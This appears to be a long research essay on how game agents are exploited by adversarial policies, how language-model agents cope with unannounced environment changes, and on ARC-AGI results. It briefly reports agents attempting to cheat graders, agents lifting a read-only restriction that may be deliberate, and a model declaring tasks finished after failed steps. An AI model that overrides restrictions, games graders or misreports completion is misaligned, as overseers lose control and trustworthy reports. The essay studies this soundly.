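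AlphaStar reached StarCraft II's top rank in 2019 by training in a *league* of networks with different jobs. The main agents train to beat every network in the league, including past versions. Main exploiters train only to beat the current main agents, which exposes those agents' weaknesses. League exploiters look for strategies that the league as a whole handles badly. The main agents then train on their losses to the exploiters, so a trick like the repeated raids that beat an early AlphaStar would ideally turn up inside the league before a human opponent found it.

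Neither method provides the minimax guarantee in practice. An equilibrium mix over a collection of policies is safe against the policies in that collection. It is safe against other policies only if the search for a policy that beats the mix is certain to find one when one exists, and training a network doesn't provide that certainty.

### What fresh attackers still find

The natural test is to train an adversarial policy against a frozen copy of the agent, a test that KataGo failed. If the adversary's average result is better than the value of the game, meaning the result it would get if both sides played optimally, the agent is exploitable by at least the difference. A failed attack doesn't prove that the agent is unexploitable, because a better attacker might succeed.

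Li, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *FightLadder*, ran this test on agents for Street Fighter, a two-player fighting game. Both sides played the same character, and the agents saw only the screen. The researchers compared five training methods, including league training and policy-space response oracles. League training produced the highest-rated agent, with an Elo rating of 1682 when playing on the left of the screen, compared with 1082 for two agents that learned only by playing each other.

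The agents were hardly any less exploitable. The fresh opponents learned to win between 88 and 100 percent of their rounds against every agent. The league-trained agents lost about 94 percent of rounds, and the agents that had only learned against each other lost 96 percent on one side of the screen and 91 percent on the other. People also beat the agents fairly consistently by crouching defensively and kicking low at the right moment.

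These agents weren't very good, so the test is limited evidence about strong programs. The game's built-in opponent, a set of hand-written rules, could beat most of them. League training also used around 700 million steps, which is a lot for this experiment but presumably very little compared with AlphaStar's training. Still, gaining hundreds of rating points gave the agents almost no protection against a specialised opponent, which fits the experience with Go.

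This kind of search can be useful even when the opponent is not new. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) automatically searched situations in a football video game and found many in which a strong trained agent did worse than other agents would have done. Developers can look for such weak spots before an opponent finds them, but only in the situations the search covers.

#### A card game

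Legends of Code and Magic is a two-player card game designed for AI research. Each player builds a deck of 30 cards from a pool. The current rules generate a new pool of 120 cards for every game, so players cannot rely on known cards. The champion program, ByteRL, plays without search. Its developers claim that their training method converges on an equilibrium, and a version for the commercial game Hearthstone beat one of China's top ten players.

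In *Learning to Beat ByteRL*, Haluška and Schmid (2024) attacked ByteRL in two stages. They first trained a network to imitate ByteRL's choices in about 110,000 games that ByteRL played against itself. This network won 42 percent of its games against ByteRL. They then trained it further by having it play against a frozen ByteRL. To control the difficulty, they limited the number of different card pools. ByteRL chose the cards for both sides, so the attack tested only the battle.

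| Number of card pools | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins of an attacker that began as a copy | 90.4% | 82.2% | 80.3% | 80.1% | 73.4% | 54.2% |
| Wins of an attacker trained from scratch | 81.2% | 78.0% | 81.2% | 72.0% | 53.3% | 41.8% |

With few pools, the champion, ByteRL, lost badly to an attacker that had started out weaker. The attacker's advantage shrank as the number of pools grew. Some of what it learned probably applied only to particular decks, but its training time was also limited, and a longer attack might have done better on the larger sets. The experiment does not establish that anyone can exploit ByteRL in the full game, where the number of pools is practically unlimited.

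*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, September 2026) applied the same attack to agents that search. A battle starts with about 2^101 possible arrangements of the hidden cards, too many for the kind of solving that Libratus did. Rubin's agent instead samples some possible hands and decks for the opponent, plays out candidate plans for the turn and one reply in each case, and picks the plan with the best average result. Theorists call such search unsound because it can favour plans that would work only if the player could later see the hidden cards.

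Search made the agent much stronger in ordinary play. Its network, trained to imitate the runner-up in the 2022 competition, won 26.8 percent of its games against ByteRL without search. With search, the agent won 51.35 percent of 10,000 games under the official time limit.

On 32 decks, the attack's win rate levelled off at 90.1 percent against ByteRL, close to the original result. It levelled off at 61.9 percent against a search agent that considered 16 possible cases and at 69.3 percent against one that considered 64. Both rates are above the 50 percent of an even contest, so the search agents were still exploitable, though much less so than ByteRL. This is encouraging for search as a defence against unforeseen play, and it fits the Go results.

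The comparison has some weak points. Rubin trained only one attacker against each defender, so the difference between 61.9 and 69.3 may be chance. The search agents also knew which cards were in the opponent's deck, and this knowledge improved their ordinary results too. Nobody has attacked the agent that beat ByteRL in the official test, and Rubin expects that agent to be easier to exploit than these versions.

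### Where the guarantee ends

Guaranteed protection against unforeseen strategies is possible in the games used for these tests, but the agents tested did not achieve it. Such a guarantee may not exist for games with more than two players.

Suppose three people each choose heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If all three choose at random with equal chances, each breaks even on average and none can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them start playing heads every time, the player who keeps randomising is the odd one out half the time, never receives anything, and loses a dollar a game on average. The other two are using a simple strategy and need not have agreed on it. The third player could stop the losses by switching to heads, but that requires predicting what the others will do, which an equilibrium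 strategy was supposed to make unnecessary.

A planner can still do well in such games. Brown and Sandholm's later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. No theorem guaranteed that Pluribus would do well against every possible group of opponents, so its success depended on how people play.

Games that are not zero-sum cause a different problem. When two cars meet on a narrow road, they can pass safely if both drivers keep left or both keep right. Both conventions are equilibria, but the cars will crash if the drivers follow different ones. An opponent willing to be hurt in order to hurt the other side can also do damage that a self-interested opponent would avoid. Li and colleagues note that researchers have not settled what the best solution to such games would be.

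The guarantee also depends on the rules staying the same. In *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026), agents learned small poker games by self-play, and an attacker then learned which of one player's legal actions to remove, and when. In the largest game, where the victim could face 5,531 distinguishable situations, the victim lost 0.63 chips per hand when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when the attacker chose which to remove. Further training did not help the victims recover.

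That last result does not mean that the agents were poor learners. In the smallest game, which uses only a jack, a queen and a king, the attacker learned to stop the victim from folding the jack or calling with the king when facing a bet. A player who must call with the worst card and fold the best one will lose money however well she plays. Kujur did not calculate the value of the altered games, so it is unclear how much of the loss a perfect player could have avoided. The opponent was usually also learning, and could get better at exploiting the victim's handicap.

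Kujur points out that CFR assumes a fixed game, so if the game changes, its solution offers no direct protection unless the program solves the new game. Libratus could work out a reply to a bet that its simplified game had left out because the rules of poker defined what the bet did. If an opponent had been reading its cards in a mirror, Libratus would have kept computing its strategy as if those cards were hidden.

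## What happens when a familiar task changes without warning?

After Kujur's card players had learned their game, an attacker changed it by repeatedly removing their legal actions. Conditions can also change without an attacker, as when a software update alters a command or a flood closes a road. In February 2019, DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced SAIL-ON, a programme on such changes. Its manager, Ted Senator, explained the problem in DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) with a game of chess whose rules change halfway through, so that the board grows or rooks start moving like bishops. A system would have to notice the change, characterise it, adapt its response and update its model of the world. DARPA believed existing systems could not do this and would keep using outdated methods until someone retrained them.

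DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), defines novelty as a situation that violates a system's stated or unstated assumptions about the world. DARPA objected that researchers often invented the surprises their own systems had to handle. In SAIL-ON, some teams therefore built software that generated changes, and others built the systems that had to cope with them. The changes fell into eight levels, which *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

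The SAIL-ON programme has ended, but researchers still divide the problem into detecting a change, diagnosing it and adjusting to it. They differ on how much time a system should get to adjust. *NovelGym* (2024), a test environment for this research, lets agents practise under the new conditions before it measures their final performance. A language-model agent usually has to adjust within a single attempt.

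### Planning puzzles in disguise

Early tests of planning by language models used altered versions of familiar puzzles. In Blocksworld, a planner rearranges stacks of labelled blocks, moving one block at a time. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated words for the actions and relations. The change in wording makes no difference to a conventional planning program, which uses only the structure of the rules. Language models of 2022 and 2023 solved some of the ordinary puzzles but almost none of the reworded ones, which suggested that they depended on wording they knew from training.

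Other tests changed more than the words. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was much worse at addition in base nine than in base ten, and at judging chess openings after the knights and bishops swapped starting squares. A later dispute was mostly about long puzzles rather than altered ones. Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models failed completely at puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi beyond a certain size. Critics replied that some solutions were too long for the models' output limits and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution.

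Newer models do far better than older ones on planning puzzles with disguised names. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new planning tasks from eight domains, then replaced every name with a random string. Their Blocksworld puzzles had up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, the earlier standard test.

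| Tasks solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

Random names still reduced the number of tasks that every language model in the table solved, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6 percent fewer. GPT-5 also found one valid plan of 1,729 steps, so the length of a solution alone does not make such models fail.

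Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure, and never recognised the other four. Its total fell by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If memory of the domains explained its success, it should have lost much less on the ones it recognised.

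Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly, as an abstract graph problem with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini 3 Pro could still solve large puzzles, but it began failing at smaller sizes than on the ordinary version, occasionally from about 90 goal blocks and consistently after 150. They also changed the structure of the ordinary puzzle by putting two goal blocks in each tower instead of one. The model succeeded about as often, but its plans were typically 25 to 35 percent longer than necessary, apparently because it switched to a less efficient method when its usual one no longer suited the puzzle.

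All these tests describe the altered puzzle in full before the model starts, so the model never has to detect a change or work out what it was, which are the first two of Senator's steps.

### Breaking one assumption

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary computer tasks, such as processing files and repairing software, but with one change to the computer's setup that the agents had to discover for themselves. The agents worked in a terminal, a text window for controlling a computer with typed commands. The tasks were otherwise familiar, unlike the games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules a player has to discover from scratch.

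Suppose an agent completes a task by saving its work in a directory called /workspace, although the instructions don't promise that it can write there. The researchers then make the directory read-only, so the same commands fail. The instructions and the grading test stay the same, and the agent can still complete the task by restoring write access.

The researchers' software, AGNI, produces such changes automatically, with GPT-5.5 doing all the work that requires a language model:

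1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. GPT-5.5 reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These concern what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it is allowed to do, and how the computer will respond.
3. It proposes changes that would make an assumption false, builds the altered environment and writes a solution that works there.
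4. AGNI runs the original solution and the new one in the altered environment. The original must fail and the new one must succeed.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times with no hint about the change, and has to succeed at least once.
6. It reads these attempts as well. AGNI discards the task if a successful attempt shows no sign of adapting, or if any attempt tries to cheat the grader.

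Checking that the original solution fails is important because many changes make no difference. For example, a read-only directory doesn't affect an agent that saves its files elsewhere. The changes also mattered for models other than GPT-5.5. Those models ran into the altered part of the environment in at least 90 percent of their attempts.

A read-only directory can also be a deliberate restriction, but an agent that lifts it still counts as having adapted. A high score therefore doesn't show that an agent knows which obstacles it should respect. Singh and colleagues suggest testing that separately.

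### How much the agents lost

The *adaptation gap* is the fall in an agent's success rate when the conditions of a task change while its goal stays the same:

adaptation gap = success rate on original tasks − success rate on changed tasks

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of unannounced changes on seven models, using three sets of tasks, with five attempts at each task and at most 32 turns per attempt. All the models used the same harness, the software that gives a model its observations and carries out its actions. The table gives success rates in percent before and after the change.

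| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
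| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse after the tasks changed, and success on the original tasks poorly predicted the size of the drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored five points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash before the change and twelve points lower after it.

The gap can make weak models look better than they are, because a low success rate can't fall by many points. On Terminal-Bench 2, Mistral-Large-3 and Kimi-2.6 have similar gaps of 14.3 and 12.4 points, but Mistral lost about two thirds of its successes and Kimi lost about a sixth.

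DARPA's 2019 description no longer fits the best of these agents. GPT-5.5 completed 72 to 80 percent of the changed tasks without retraining. But breaking a single assumption reduced its successes by almost a quarter on Endless Terminals, where it had been nearly perfect.

These figures don't measure how often a change in everyday use would defeat an agent, because AGNI keeps only changes that break a known solution. A random change would presumably do less harm on average. GPT-5.5 rated 72 percent of the changes 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice, which suggests they were fairly realistic, though it was rating its own work and may not be a fair judge.

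SAIL-ON kept the people who created the surprises apart from those who had to handle them, but AGNI used GPT-5.5 both to create the changes and to attempt the altered tasks. This may have hurt GPT-5.5's score, since the changes target assumptions from its own attempts. It also helped, because AGNI threw out every altered task that GPT-5.5 failed all eight times. The test set therefore excludes the changes that defeated it every time, which are the ones an opponent would look for.

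GPT-5.5 dates from April 2026 and stronger models have appeared since, so its scores don't show the limit of what current models can do. Singh and colleagues also didn't test several changes at once or very long tasks, and they didn't compare the agents with people, who might also lose time and make mistakes under the same conditions.

### Why did some agents adapt better?

To check whether the changed tasks were harder even for agents that knew about the change, Singh and colleagues repeated the Endless Terminals tests with instructions that stated the exact change but not how to handle it. Giving agents this information closed an average of 71.7 percent of the adaptation gap, with individual models ranging from 59.2 to 82.1 percent. Most of the loss therefore came from not knowing what had changed. The rest presumably came from the extra work and from failures to use the information.

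Agents often saw signs of the change without working out the cause. GPT-5.5 labelled the steps of each attempt, and the labels show that GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 noticed something unexpected about equally often.

| Share of attempts that reached each stage | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that something was wrong | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the cause | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Found a way past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |

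Models that adapted poorly were more likely to repeat an action that had just failed. Grok did this at least once in 41 percent of its attempts, compared with 10 percent for GPT-5.5. Mistral declared the task finished right after a failed or incomplete step in 31 percent of its attempts, compared with 14 percent for GPT-5.5. The models that adapted best took 1.4 to 2.2 more turns on changed tasks than on the originals, while those that adapted worst took less than one extra turn.

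Reasoning settings may explain part of the difference, since GPT-5.5 ran with high reasoning effort and Grok ran without reasoning. More reasoning raised GPT-5.4-mini's success on changed tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 percent. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash adapted well with its reasoning turned off, and Kimi did slightly worse at high effort than at medium.

The same model could also adapt in one attempt and fail in another. In a task that required starting a server, GPT-5.4-mini once read the error log, found that a launch command was blocked, and started the server without it. In another attempt it kept trying variations that used the blocked command.

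Some changes produce no error message. One task was to count how many lines in a set of log files contained each of the words ERROR, WARNING and INFO. The altered version stored the same text in a different encoding, with extra zero bytes between the letters, so an ordinary search found nothing. In one attempt, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zero counts as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and decoded the files, which gave the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another attempt, GPT-5.5, the stronger model, also treated the zero counts as suspect, but it repeated the search and concluded that the words weren't there.

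### Does practice with changes help?

Singh and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded it for completing tasks. The table shows its success on Endless Terminals tasks it had not trained on.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 7.1% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and a changed version of each | 59.8% | 29.5% |
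| The same, with a stated purpose for every command | 64.3% | 37.9% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks, with practice at predicting the terminal's output | 68.7% | 26.3% |

Ordinary training improved the model's results by about 21 points on the original tasks but by only four on changed ones, so the adaptation gap between the two grew from 29.2 to 45.8 points. Replacing half of the training tasks with changed versions of the other half more than doubled the model's success on changed tasks without reducing its success on the originals.

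The researchers then had the model label every command as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. This improved results on changed tasks by about eight further points. Extra rewards for particular patterns of behaviour helped very little. The best scheme reached 38.8 percent and the worst 25.1 percent.

In the last row of the table, a model that also learned to predict the terminal's output did almost as well on changed tasks as one that had practised with changes, and much better on the original tasks. This suggests that there are other ways to improve adaptation besides practising with changes. Learning how computers respond to commands may help an agent notice when one responds differently.

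AGNI generated the changes for both training and testing, so the tests show improvement only on new examples of the kinds of change the agents had trained on. On TB-Lite, a separate source of tasks, training with changes raised success on changed tasks only from 2.7 to 5.0 percent. KataGo was still vulnerable to new kinds of ring after training on rings. Testing these agents for a similar weakness would require changes from a different generator or from people trying to defeat them.

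### Constraints that appear along the way

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPlanBench*, studied the last part of the problem, adjusting to a change once the agent knows about it. They gave ten language models 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit, each with many hidden constraints. Some constraints are facts about the world (there is no iron in the house), and others are the user's wishes (no tools that produce high heat). At the middle level of difficulty, a task has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

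The model proposes a plan in words and learns about a constraint only when the plan breaks it. It must then revise the plan to satisfy every constraint it has learned about so far. The model fails a task if it runs out of turns or goes two turns in a row without either finding a valid plan or breaking a new constraint. A valid plan succeeds only if language-model judges also rate it at least 4 out of 5 on average for each of feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety.

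GPT-5 did best, succeeding on 67.75 percent of the tasks. GPT-5-Mini reached 61.89 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro 34.53 percent and Qwen3-8B 14.38 percent. All ten models did worse as the number of constraints grew.

The models satisfied the constraints more often than they produced a good plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced a plan that broke no constraints in 91 percent of the tasks and GPT-5 in 90 percent, but the judges rejected many of these plans. Average scores were lowest for effectiveness and physical plausibility. Forgetting the constraints was not the main problem. When Liu and colleagues listed all the known constraints for the model at every turn, valid plans typically became 5 to 15 percentage points more common, but the overall success rate rose by less than three points for three of the four models tested.

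Some plans may have been rejected more because of the tasks than the models. Each new constraint removes an obvious option, and the remaining ones may be awkward. Liu and colleagues used a known solution to ensure that every task stayed possible, but the judges might have faulted even that solution on some count. Users' wishes caused more trouble than missing tools, perhaps because a single wish can exclude many tools. For example, a user who objects to high heat rules out the iron and probably the steamer and the hair dryer.

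The more successful models also ran into more constraints per turn. Liu and colleagues suggest that these models proposed more varied plans after each setback, which would expose more constraints and make the models more likely to find a plan that works.

In the terminal tasks, which had only one change, telling the agent about it recovered most of the lost performance. In the household tasks, the models found out exactly which constraints they had broken but still failed often as the constraints accumulated. The tasks and grading differ too much to compare the results directly, but an opponent who keeps adding restrictions might cause an agent more trouble than one who relies on a single hidden change.

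## Can AI systems master games and puzzles that are new to them?

The agents that Singh and colleagues tested had already learned how a computer terminal works, and the researchers changed one thing about it. In a stricter test, a system gets a completely unfamiliar task and has to work out everything, including the goal. Such a test is hard to build for language models, which are trained on much of the public internet and on practice material that their developers keep secret. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether a puzzle is new to a model.

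François Chollet, an AI researcher, has been building tests of this kind since 2019. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how well it performs any particular task. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs his ARC-AGI series of tests. Its designers keep the tasks that count towards official scores secret. They also restrict the tasks to what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, space and motion that people have without schooling. In the newest version, ARC-AGI-3, a player can discover the rules only by acting.

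### How hidden puzzles wore out

A task in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to let objects fall as if under gravity, or to delete everything except the largest object. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the original hidden tasks solved 97 and 98 percent of them, and between them they solved every task.

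The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20 percent of the tasks with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered without reasoning did badly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the newest test, credits the breakthrough to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reasoned in writing before answering.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with tasks that need several steps of reasoning. They take people about five minutes on average, compared with half a minute for the first version, but at least two untrained testers solved each one. OpenAI's o3 scored about 3 percent in May 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6 percent by the end of that year's competition, according to ARC Prize. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 90 percent in July 2026, as Alberto notes in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

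The designers doubt that better reasoning alone explains this rise. Each hidden puzzle was new, but the hidden set as a whole resembled the public one. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, then repeat this millions of times. The model will then have practised on something close to almost any puzzle in the hidden set. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one clue that something like this happened, deliberately or not. The test gives models grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta, although its instructions mentioned neither the colour code nor the name of the test.

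Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with only 75 million parameters that learned solely from ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one graphics processor. The company reports that it solved about 76 percent of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks but only about 17 percent of ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format. A system can therefore score well on ARC-AGI-1 without broad ability, and its skill can carry over poorly to harder puzzles of the same kind.

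### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reactions don't help. The games come with no instructions and contain no letters, numbers, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

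*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several levels of one of the public games, which has the uninformative code name ls20. A new player presses keys, watches what moves, and gradually finds out that the aim is to carry a symbol to a goal. The symbol has to match a target, and touching certain markers rotates it. Energy is limited, and each station that restores it works only once, which a player may not discover until returning to a used one. A later level adds a marker that changes the symbol's colour. By level 5 the marker that rotates the symbol moves, so the player has to time the contact.

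The designers tried to make every game different from known video games and from the others in the set. One check compares programs that solve the games. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. The designers also removed levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, though they were more lenient with the opening levels, which serve as tutorials.

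Only 25 of the games are public. Another 55 form the semi-private set, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. This carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the companies' servers. The last 55 are for a competition, and only a small group of people sees them. After their experience with the older tests, the designers made the private games different from the public ones and harder.

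### How the scoring works

The score for a level compares the system's number of actions with that of people who were also playing for the first time. If h is the human baseline and a is the number of actions the system took,

level score = (h / a)²

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the system takes 50. Its score is (20/50)² = 0.16, or 16 percent. With 40 actions it would get 25 percent, and with 20 it would get 100. Squaring punishes systems that finish by trying everything. A system that beats the baseline can earn a little more than 100 percent, up to a cap of 115. (The paper's printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132 percent, but its text gives 115.)

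Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes five fifteenths. Completing only the first three at the human pace therefore earns (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 percent. ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times as many actions on a level as a typical human, so a system's score on almost every level is either zero or at least about 4 percent.

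Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The often-repeated claim that people can solve 100 percent of the games is based on this rule and doesn't mean that an average person gets full marks. The baseline for each level is roughly the median performance of the people who finished it. OpenAI estimated from the published records of human play that the average tester scored 48 percent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low human score, which would make its models look better, but people who gave up partway must have pulled the average well below 100 percent.

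The formula counts only moves, not the reasoning behind them. A developer can pay for a model to reason longer, but people can't buy extra thinking in the same way. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra's highest-scoring run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game.

### From half a percent to 99.9

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the leading models all scored below 1 percent. In the first published results, reported in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25 percent. The models were then measured against the second-best of the ten human players. After ARC Prize adopted an easier baseline in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50 percent. Even if every game had ten levels, a system that cleared only the tutorials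 at the human pace would score 1.8 percent, so the best model was failing or struggling with most tutorials.

Claude Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 percent. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent in one harness and 99.9 percent in another on the same semi-private games.

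The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, keeps only the notes the model writes in its visible replies and discards its private reasoning after every move. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer built for its own products. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

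| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra hardly needed to reason between moves when its memory was intact. With the standard harness, more reasoning mostly helped, but the model did better with none than with a little. This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, it reasoned in its visible replies, which that harness keeps.

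OpenAI had found the same problem with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol worked out each game afresh at every move because it could see its past moves but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent and cut the text it generated to a sixth of the previous amount.

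#### Does the harness deserve the credit?

The foundation's own early tests give the strongest reason to discount results from special harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and stayed at 0 on another. People had built part of the solution into the harness, which didn't help where that solution didn't apply.

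The Provider Adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games. Chollet makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, where he rules out harnesses made for the test but accepts general settings that are open to every customer, provided that the cost and settings are reported. People who play the games also remember why they made their last move. The 99.9 percent figure is therefore more informative for judging whether a machine can learn new rules, while the 62.7 percent figure is better for comparing Astra with earlier models.

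Comparing scores from different harnesses exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the standard harness. But better memory can't explain the whole difference between the models. Sol had much the same memory features when it scored 38.3 percent on the easier public games. When both models used the standard harness, Astra still scored eight times as high as Sol.

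Astra also learned the games quickly. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because a machine might need far more exploration to solve a game. Brute-force methods still need that extra exploration, but the leading models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they understand it, to play about as efficiently as a person.

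### Learning new rules or practising a type of game?

ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump in July to stronger logical reasoning. Training on similar games could also explain it. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have made many games of the same kind and trained the model on them without seeing any of the secret ones. Anthropic has not said what caused the gain.

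Guanghan Ning, who runs a private test of interactive puzzle games called Witness, found signs of such training. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, level with Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5, although it was well ahead of Fable on ARC-AGI-3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also much smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. In a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8.

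Greg Kamradt, one of the creators of ARC-AGI-3, replied that a puzzle with common mechanics is a poor test of novelty and that one bad game may be a fluke. Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on a few ARC-AGI-3 games, though it was far behind overall. Ning clarified that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall, but by less. He compared this with programming, where models first mastered the standard tests and then became useful for programming as the tests grew more varied.

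Both sides agree that the model improved but disagree about how broadly the improvement applies. DiG-bench, a set of text games from August 2026, offers evidence from a different format. The player sees short strings of letters, numbers and symbols and has to discover both the rules and how to win. In one game, the player can ask whether chosen strings satisfy a hidden rule, then takes a quiz, losing a life for each wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues ran Astra on the 21 public games with a basic harness. Astra won 11 games at medium reasoning effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum.

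OpenAI released Astra only weeks after DiG-bench appeared, so it presumably had little chance to train on these games. The games also look nothing like coloured grids, so Astra's success at both is hard to explain by practice with one format. That success may still owe much to practice with games that have hidden rules, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much Astra had. But if such practice carries over to new games in a new format, it has produced at least part of the general skill that the tests are meant to measure.

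That would contradict the claim in the foundation's own paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, that models reason well only in fields where they have plenty of knowledge and where training can check their answers exactly. The claim fairly described models that scored half a percent, and it may still hold for fields without clear right answers. But the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was built to fall outside any model's knowledge, and Astra now beats the typical human player at it.

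### Writing the rules down as a program

A chess program can search ahead in any position because its programmers supplied the rules. *Schema*, published in September 2026, describes a harness that gives a language model something similar in a game whose rules nobody has told it. The model writes down what it believes about the game as a computer program, which predicts what each action will do. The harness then supports four kinds of work:

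1. Hypothesise: the model writes or revises the program, including what the objects are and how they affect one another.
2. Certify: the harness replays every move made so far and lists the cases where the program's prediction differs from what happened.
3. Plan: the model searches inside the program for actions that reach a goal, or that would settle an open question about the rules. None of this uses up moves in the real game.
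4. Act with verification: the harness carries out the plan one move at a time and stops at the first wrong prediction.

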